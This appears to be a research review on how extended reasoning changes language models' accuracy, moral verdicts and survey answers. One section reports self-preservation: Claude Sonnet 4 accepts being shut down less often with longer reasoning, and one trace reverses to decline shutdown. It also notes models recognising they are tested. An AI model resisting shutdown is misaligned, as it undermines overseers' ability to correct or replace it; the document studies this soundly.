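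## Tasks on which longer thinking makes answers worse

At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of its logic puzzles and kept its answers under pressure. On some other tasks, accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, an effect called inverse scaling in test-time compute. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect and tested them on nine reasoning models: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

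They built new tasks because existing ones rarely showed the effect. Three of the models did about equally well at every reasoning length on four sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which adds irrelevant facts. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference on nine older tasks known for larger models doing worse than smaller ones. The new tasks therefore show that longer thinking can lower accuracy, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

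### Three ways to ask for more reasoning

In the controlled setup, the system prompt included a token budget of up to 16,384, a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". The OpenAI models ran at low, medium and high effort instead. For a budget of zero, the team turned thinking off where it could and told the model not to think. Larger budgets produced longer reasoning traces, though not in proportion. The team grouped answers by requested budget.

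In the natural setup, the prompt did not mention a budget. The team sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks. This holds the question fixed, but like other comparisons of naturally short and long traces, it can't show whether the length caused the errors.

In the cautioned setup, the model was given a token budget but told that it didn't need to use all of it. This shows whether the instruction to use every token caused a decline. The model may still take a budget of 16,384 tokens as a sign that a question is hard.

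### Counting two fruits

In the simplest task, the model counts the things a user has. In Gema and colleagues' example, the user has an apple and an orange, and according to a friend's riddle there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The correct number of fruits is always two. Each prompt contained one to five numerical distractors like this probability, with 500 questions for each number of distractors.

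With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer in the controlled setup, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further in the natural setup, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but didn't decline in the controlled one. R1's drop is weaker evidence than Claude's that longer reasoning causes errors, because the distractors could have made R1's reasoning both longer and wrong. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect, perhaps partly because its reasoning traces were shorter.

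One of Opus 4's mistakes shows how distractors can mislead a model. The prompt described a board game and a video game, gave a 13% probability that they were imported, and said the total was probably even and very unlikely to exceed 38. With thinking off, the model answered two. With the largest thinking budget, it more than once considered answering two, but returned to the percentages each time and finally answered 26, because 13 × 2 is even and less than 38. Gema and colleagues found that models tend to use all the information in a prompt, which often helps, and that longer reasoning gives them more opportunity to do so.

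The Claude models also became less accurate in the cautioned setup, so the instruction to use every token doesn't fully explain their errors. Confusion in individual traces doesn't explain them either, because that setup also grouped answers by requested budget. The Claude counting results are therefore the study's best evidence that asking for more reasoning can lower accuracy.

The kind of distractor also mattered. When Python snippets replaced the probabilities, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup, R1's hardly changed, and o3's improved with longer reasoning. Distractors from unrelated subjects had almost no effect at any reasoning length, lowering accuracy by at most about two percentage points. These included philosophical remarks about the essence of an apple and a claim that 90% of models agree with the user that there are four items.

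### Familiar puzzles with trivial questions

Gema and colleagues suspected that some wording leads models to expect a difficult problem. To test this, they wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. In one, they told models that in a room of n people there's a 50.7% chance that two have the same birthday, then asked how many rooms there are (one).

Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning in both the controlled and the natural setup. Their traces often began by naming the paradox and then applied the real paradox's solution. Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy in the controlled setup, most clearly for o3. According to the team, the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model read the question actually asked. OpenAI hides its reasoning traces, so for o3 only the pattern of accuracy supports this explanation.

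### Predicting grades

In another task, models used records of study, sleep, exercise, social life and stress to predict the grades of 500 real students on a scale of 0 to 10. Study hours had the strongest correlation with the true grades, at 0.73. With thinking off, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours fairly closely. As its thinking budget grew, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades poorly.

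For example, one student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9. The true grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without thinking, 6.7 with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. With both budgets, it reasoned that so much exercise and so little sleep must hurt the student's work.

Worked examples largely removed the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model made smaller errors, and reasoning length no longer affected the errors of any model except o3-mini. The models started from the grade of the most similar student and adjusted it. In one case, the new student had studied for 9.5 hours, and a student in the examples had studied for 9.4 hours and received a grade of 8.98. Opus 4 predicted 8.9, and the true grade was 8.98.

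This correction works only if the examples fit the case. Gema and colleagues also built a dataset with several groups of students, in which those who studied more had lower grades within each group but higher grades overall. When the examples came from the student's own group, the typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 points. When they came from a different group, it was 1.2 to 1.5 points, and no amount of reasoning reduced it.

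### Logic puzzles and struggling traces

The last of the main tasks used 200 logic puzzles. In the largest, eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, flower, sport, football team and so on. Clues such as "the person at the 7th position is the tennis player" determine who has what. The setups gave nearly opposite results on these puzzles.

| Task | Longer reasoning on request | Naturally longer reasoning |
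|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | Claude models got worse, o3-mini and o3 stayed near perfect, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved | Claude models, o4-mini and all the open-weight models got worse |
| Counting, code distractors | Claude models got worse, OpenAI models improved | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse, most others changed little |
| Grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 got worse, Qwen3-32B improved | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse, most others showed no clear trend |
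| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved, most others showed no clear trend | All nine models got worse |

Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose the length themselves. A simpler explanation, which Muennighoff and colleagues gave for mathematics, is that reasoning traces grow long because the model is trying to correct a mistake. The puzzle traces fit this, since in the longest ones the model tested many hypotheses in response to contradictions. On one puzzle, the shortest trace took 6,205 tokens and was right, while the longest took 21,774 and was wrong. Stopping the longest trace at 6,205 tokens would probably not have produced the right answer.

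Later work supports this explanation. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that models' failed attempts at a reasoning puzzle had longer traces than their successful attempts at the same puzzle, whereas people spent slightly less time on the puzzles they failed. The link between long traces and errors also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to mathematics problems into tenths by length. R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% and fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth, while a thinking version of Qwen3 still scored 84.4% there, a few points below its best. Harder problems may account for part of R1's fall.

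Even so, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach a correct answer partway through a trace and then abandon it as they keep reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts*, by Zhou, Ling and colleagues, associates longer reasoning with abandoning correct answers. To measure the effect on accuracy, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut traces from six open-weight models at many points and generated 16 answers from each point. Answers from the complete trace were, on average, 9 percentage points less accurate than answers from the best earlier point.

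That figure overestimates the harm. Each accuracy measurement is rough because it uses only 16 answers, so the cutting point that scores best does so partly by luck. Suppose a trace's true accuracy is 50% at each of 20 cutting points, so that further thinking has no effect. The highest of the 20 measured values would still average about 73%, and the complete trace would seem to have lost 23 points. In some later stretches of the traces, more steps lowered accuracy than raised it, which is better evidence of real harm, though most later steps did neither.

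### Answers about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of questions about AI risk from Model-Written Evals, the collection that Hägele and colleagues later used to study error-incoherence. They analysed one set of 953 questions, Survival Instinct, in detail because its trends were the clearest. One question begins "We developed a better AI assistant and have decided to unplug you" and asks whether the model is okay with that. The dataset labels acceptance as the aligned answer.

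As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed between 71% and 72% for R1. With 953 questions, a 13-point fall is far too large to be sampling noise.

Most of the other question sets showed flat or noisy trends. In several models, answers about accepting changes to their training objectives became less aligned when reasoning was first turned on, but changed little as reasoning got longer. With o3-mini, longer reasoning made answers less aligned on a set about preferring immediate rewards and more aligned on Survival Instinct. With 15 sets and nine models, a few clear trends in each direction are unsurprising, and Sonnet 4's result doesn't represent how models generally respond to more thinking.

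Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged something like a preference but usually discussed shutdown in terms of usefulness to users. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote more about its inner states and used more emotional language, but often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated. In one long trace, it chose to accept being unplugged because users would get better help, then kept reasoning, wrote of "a subtle reluctance", and reversed its answer.

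The prompt may have encouraged such reversals. The team reports this task only for the controlled setup, in which the model was instructed to keep thinking until it had used its whole budget. A model that reaches an answer early must then fill the rest of the budget, and reconsidering the answer is an obvious way to do so. Running the task with the cautioned prompt would have tested this explanation.

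Calling the change inverse scaling also assumes that accepting shutdown is the better answer. Developers have good reasons to want that answer, but a model that says it would mind being turned off has not made a mistake the way a model that counts 26 games has, so "drift" is a better term for the change.

Drift alone doesn't measure either kind of stability. If Sonnet 4 had accepted shutdown 60% of the time on every question with short reasoning and 47% of the time with long reasoning, two answers to the same question would have agreed 52% of the time with short reasoning and 50% with long. If it had instead answered each question consistently at each length, but switched from accepting to declining on 13% of the questions when it reasoned longer, the averages would have been the same and agreement would have been perfect at both lengths. Measuring framing stability would require grouping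 questions that pose the same choice in different words, which the published averages don't do.

### Which results have later tests

Nobody seems to have rerun the full set of tasks on models released in 2026. In the closest thing to a replication, *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) applied the natural-length method to four other benchmarks, using models from 2025. Without distractors, accuracy fell with length on a set of difficult reasoning problems and on BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, but rose on a question-answering task and a customer-service task. When they added distractors written to resemble the question, accuracy fell with length on all four benchmarks in every model they tested. These results extend the pattern to more realistic tasks, but its cause remains uncertain.

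The same team reused the counting questions with a small Qwen3 model and measured how strongly it attended to each part of the prompt. The model attended far more to the distractors when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This supports the distraction explanation, although the team didn't vary reasoning length in this test.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) used stray instructions inside a reference text as distractors. Turning thinking on made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring them, but tended to help larger models. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that longer reasoning traces in Qwen3 models predicted more socially biased answers, as did traces labeled as overthinking. Each still predicted bias after accounting for the other. These are correlations, and an ambiguous question could produce both a long trace and a biased answer.

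Newer evidence suggests that longer reasoning can reduce self-preservation bias. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the bias through logical inconsistencies in models' answers. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b showed almost half the bias it showed at low effort. Suppressing Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised its rate from 41.6% to 85.6%. A thinking version of Qwen3-30B scored 43.4 points lower than the ordinary version, but the two have different weights. Longer reasoning sometimes led models to recognise that they were being tested, which could explain part of the improvement. These results don't directly contradict the Survival Instinct test, which used different models and a different measure, but they make it hard to claim that longer thinking generally strengthens self-preservation.

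*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) comes closer to moral judgment. It gave models 285 decisions in which they could protect a particular subject at the expense of better consequences, sampled each decision four times, and varied only the thinking effort. Inserting reasoning that prioritized protection made models more likely to protect the subject. Raising the effort did not, and in several models it made protection less common, though the decline was not steady. Longer thinking evidently did not just give models more chances to reason their way to protecting the subject.

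| Result from 2025 | Later test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with distractors | *Lost in the Noise*, same questions, one model | More attention to distractors in wrong answers, length not varied |
| Errors on famous paradoxes | None found | |
| Grade predictions and worked examples | None found | |
| Decline with natural length | *Lost in the Noise*, other benchmarks | Mixed without distractors, consistent with them |
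| Sonnet 4 on Survival Instinct | *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias*, other models and measure | Less bias with more reasoning |

### From distractors to moral framing

A numerical distractor is like an irrelevant frame in that neither should change the answer. If Opus 4 always counts correctly without distractors, its drop to 85–90% accuracy with them is a framing gap of 10 to 15 percentage points, which appears only when the model thinks for longer. One might expect the same pattern in moral dilemmas.

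The comparison works best for details added to a prompt, such as an arbitrary number or an irrelevant fact about a person. It works less well when the same outcome is worded as a gain or a loss. "200 of 600 will be saved" and "400 of 600 will die" contain the same information, so neither version gives an extra detail to a model that tries to use everything in the prompt. Working through the numbers might even lead the model to notice that the two are equivalent.

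Added details that look relevant should do the most harm. Probabilities and code misled models doing calculations, while philosophy and reported opinions barely affected them. Blandfort and colleagues found something similar with moral choices, where reasoning usually weakened the effect of irrelevant cues more than that of relevant ones. Kraishan's anchoring vignettes are the closest match to a numerical distractor. Reasoning did not reliably increase or decrease bias in those vignettes, but the traces were much shorter than the longest budgets in the counting task.

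Distraction is harder to identify in moral questions than in grade prediction. The grade data show that study hours matter most, so a model that shifts its attention to sleep is making a mistake. No dataset gives the correct weight of loyalty against honesty, so when a longer trace gives more weight to a promise that a short one mentioned only in passing, the model may have become distracted or may have noticed something important. Correcting the model with worked examples has the same problem, because their verdicts come from whoever wrote them rather than from real outcomes like students' grades, and reasoning can make a model follow biased examples more closely.

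Errors caused by familiar framing may carry over to moral verdicts more easily. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people and the side track is empty. A model that recognises the trolley problem might weigh one death against five, although nobody has to die. Because the right verdict is obvious, a researcher could count errors at each reasoning length, then present the same choice as a factory accident to see whether the errors disappear.

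Irrelevant text can change answers about values, even in models that reason. *Lost in the Noise* put unrelated material in front of the Survival Instinct questions and generally counted a question as passed if at least one of eight sampled answers accepted shutdown. An unrelated chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate from 84.4% to 53.7%, and unrelated documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 84.7% to 49.5%. R1 passed every question with unrelated documents and 90.6% with chat histories. The added text was usually over 12,000 tokens long, so some models may have lost track of the question. The paper did not compare reasoning lengths on this task, so it does not show whether more thinking would have made the shift larger or smaller.

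## Which way thinking moves moral and survey answers

Dual-process theory holds that deliberation makes people's moral judgments more utilitarian, and thinking can do the same to models. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave far more utilitarian answers to two famous dilemmas than GPT-4o, which answers directly, and they asked whether better reasoning would bring a "utilitarian turn". Later experiments have found that thinking often leads models to save more lives, though on some questions it moves verdicts the other way. Much of the apparent turn comes from refusals, answer formats and differences between models.

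### Refusals that looked like principles

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models and several wordings of each dilemma. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge. The original prompt only named the dilemma ("You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?"), while another version described it in full. The table shows how often each model endorsed sacrificing one person, out of 100 answers per prompt.

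| Model | Trolley, named | Trolley, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (no reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear verdict in 69% of its answers to that prompt, so its 14% doesn't reflect a moral objection to pulling the lever. When the prompt described the scenario, all four models nearly always pulled the lever. The reasoning and non-reasoning models do differ on the footbridge case, but the difference also depends on the wording. When Himmelreich asked whether pushing was "morally permissible", GPT-4o-mini said yes 92% of the time and o3-mini 53%.

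Himmelreich concludes that, on the trolley problem, reasoning makes answers more robust to rewording but not more utilitarian. GPT-4o-mini's results weaken the conclusion about robustness, because the model was about as robust without reasoning, answering yes 88% to 100% of the time. It answered yes even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its stability probably had little to do with the dilemma.

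None of these comparisons isolates the effect of thinking, since the four models have different weights. Results also varied with the date of testing, as they did in Huang's experiments. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 30% of the time on one day and 14% nine days later, with the same prompt and model version.

### Trolley problems with the same weights

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 trolley problems under ten ethical frames. In nine frames, they told the model to follow an outlook such as utilitarianism, deontology or family loyalty, and in the tenth they gave no such guidance. With thinking, the share of answers in favor of pulling the lever rose from 59% to 66% for Qwen and by 7 points for Gemini.

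Those two comparisons probably use the same weights with and without reasoning, because Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in the study's lists of both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI comparisons are between different models. Claude Sonnet 4 also appears in both lists, but the paper reports that its agreement with the public decreased while giving the figures as 56% and then 59%, so its result is unusable.

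Each model answered each combination of dilemma and frame only once. If the 7-point rise covers all 270 combinations, it amounts to about 19 answers, some of which could be due to ordinary variation between runs. The ethical frame had a much larger effect, with average yes-rates ranging from 31% under family loyalty to 82% under utilitarianism.

A higher yes-rate also may not mean more utilitarian verdicts. In one of the 27 problems, pulling the lever diverts the trolley from a good citizen to a criminal, so one person dies either way. Because "yes" always meant acting, thinking may have weakened a preference for inaction, as step-by-step reasoning did in Lee and colleagues' study, or changed a bias toward the word "yes".

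*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) more directly measured lives saved. In its 640 scenarios, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which of two groups to save. Where the groups differed in size, each model received a score from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). The average score across models was 0.64 when they were prompted to decide and then give reasons, and 0.79 when they were prompted to reason first. The same models answered both prompts, so this is good evidence that reasoning before deciding shifts their choices toward the larger group.

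Switching on built-in thinking raised the score only slightly in two Qwen3 models, from 0.92 to 0.94 and from 0.95 to 1.00. The versions without built-in thinking also reasoned step by step in their visible answers, so this comparison is between two kinds of reasoning, and their scores had little room to rise. Samway and colleagues report a significant increase across six pairs of models, but most of it comes from pairs whose two models have different weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B (0.58) and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (0.87).

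When models reasoned before deciding, they saved more lives, but the reasons they gave became more deontological. The team had another model label each reason as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, or deontological, such as treating everyone equally. The consequentialist share minus the deontological share was 0.23 when models decided first and 0.05 when they reasoned first. Built-in thinking instead shifted the two Qwen3 models' reasons toward consequentialism, from −0.04 to 0.13 and from −0.23 to −0.01.

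Treating everyone equally counts as deontological under this scheme, but it can still lead a model to save five people over one, even if the five are criminals and the one is a doctor. Models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. Someone dies whichever way the car goes, so a person who rejects utilitarianism could easily choose the larger group too. Scenarios that set a rule against a better outcome are a stronger test, and in Reblitz-Richardson's, moral reasoning moved models toward the rule.

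Other results also show no single direction. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, covered taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between AI principles. According to its abstract, non-reasoning models were closer to human intuitions, while reasoning-enabled ones favoured "consequentialist or rule-based choices", sometimes at the expense of autonomy or privacy. Consequentialist and rule-based choices often conflict, so this is a move away from intuition rather than toward utilitarianism. The abstract refers both to prompting for fast or reasoned answers and to reasoning and non-reasoning models, so it is unclear whether the comparison used the same weights.

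Madur held the weights fixed, and thinking shifted the models' self-chosen ethical labels by at most about 5 percentage points, in a direction that varied by model. The shift can be larger on narrower questions. Reasoning made models more honest when honesty had a downside, and made Claude Sonnet 4 less willing to accept being shut down. Neither change is clearly a move toward or away from utilitarianism.

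### Imitating a survey respondent

Researchers use opinion surveys either to find out what a language model answers by default or to test whether it can predict what a particular person would answer, given facts about that person. A model could become better at imitating a conservative pensioner without any change in its default answers.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, tested how well three open-weight models could imitate participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. The models received information about each of 500 participants and predicted that person's answers to 183 other questions. Thinking changed each model's average accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points.

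Thinking had a clearer effect on the spread of answers. For each question with ordered or numerical answers, the researchers calculated what they call the variance ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the imitated people divided by the standard deviation of the real answers. A ratio below 1 means the model made people too similar. For Gemma 4, thinking raised the average ratio from 0.83 to 0.93. Random errors could also have widened the spread, but the correlation between predicted and real answers rose slightly (by 0.036), which suggests the model distinguished between people a little better.

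Of the three models, only Gemma 4 used the same weights with and without reasoning. The researchers switched its reasoning on by changing the prompt. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, they used separate reasoning versions.

The variance ratio measures differences between imitated people, not resample stability or framing stability. Also, only about seven of the survey's 183 test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality. The others covered matters such as work, housing and income.

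*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the International Social Survey Programme, which has far more opinion questions and covers topics such as religion, inequality and the role of government. Models predicted a person's answers from a demographic profile, usually getting 30% to 40% right, compared with 22% for random guessing. Thinking raised accuracy by 0.51 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 0.89 points for Qwen3-32B. Many answers could have changed despite these small gains, and accuracy doesn't measure whether the changes favoured one side of an issue.

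### The Political Compass with thinking on and off

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of political opinions. It uses the Political Compass Test, which asks how strongly a respondent agrees with 62 propositions. The test scores the respondent from −10 to 10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

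Four sizes of Qwen 3 took the test in English with thinking on and off. Each model answered without a persona and under five political personas, such as libertarian left or centrist, giving 24 combinations of model and persona. For each combination, the team used 300 prompts that varied features such as the instructions, answer labels and option order. The model wrote a free answer to each proposition and then matched it to one of the test's four options.

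With thinking on, the results varied less from prompt to prompt. The area that the 300 results covered on the two axes shrank in all 24 combinations, typically by about half. The standard deviation typically fell by 44% on the social axis and 15% on the economic axis.

This suggests that thinking makes Qwen 3's overall political position less dependent on wording, but the experiment cannot show that thinking alone did so, because the two modes also used different temperatures, other sampling settings and token limits. In a separate test without written answers, Debevc and colleagues found that changing the temperature could substantially change how much Qwen's results depended on the prompt. The 300 results also mix the effects of wording with random variation between generated answers.

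Thinking also moved the average economic position slightly to the left, by 0.33 points (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56). Reversing a single economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the position by 1.11 points on average, so this shift is equivalent to reversing one of the 18 answers in about 30% of tests. On the social axis, the average shift was 0.20 points in the libertarian direction, but the interval included zero and the 8-billion-parameter model moved the other way.

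Twenty of the 24 combinations involved a persona, so these averages mostly describe role-play. A leftward shift could mean that a model played a right-wing persona less well or a left-wing persona better. Only the four combinations without a persona bear on the models' own stated opinions, and an average over all 24 doesn't show what happened in them.

No other experiment seems to have tested the stability of political answers with thinking on and off. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) gave eight models four-stage role-play scenarios and found that the models' scores varied more across paraphrases in the later stages. They did not vary thinking, but their scenarios would suit such a test. Asking each question several times in each wording, without a persona, would measure how stable the answers are across repeated runs and across wordings.

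### Why an audit at one setting may not cover another

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 moral questions 50 times each with thinking off, and the model never changes its verdict on any question. With thinking on, it might be just as consistent but give the opposite verdict on nine of the questions. More repetitions with thinking off would not reveal this difference. Comparing the average verdicts in the two modes might not either, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

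*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, when asked for a risky, debt-funded strategy for buying GameStop shares, refused with thinking off and began to help with thinking on. A single pair of responses could differ by chance, but an audit of only one mode could miss a difference like this.

Testing the same setting that users choose may still not be enough, because many models decide for themselves whether to think about a given prompt. If a model thinks on a share q of calls, the overall probability of a "permissible" verdict is

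p = q × p_thinking + (1 − q) × p_direct,

where p_thinking and p_direct are the probabilities of that verdict on calls with and without thinking. For GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort, Huang's figures put q at 0.38 on yes/no prompts and 0.79 on lettered ones. Suppose that a model with those rates says "permissible" 80% of the time when it thinks and 40% when it doesn't. It would then give that verdict on about 55% of the yes/no prompts and 72% of the lettered ones. An auditor who used one format would misjudge the model's behaviour in the other by 17 points, even though the effort setting was the same and the format affected only how often the model thought. Reporting the verdicts with and without thinking separately would reveal the cause.
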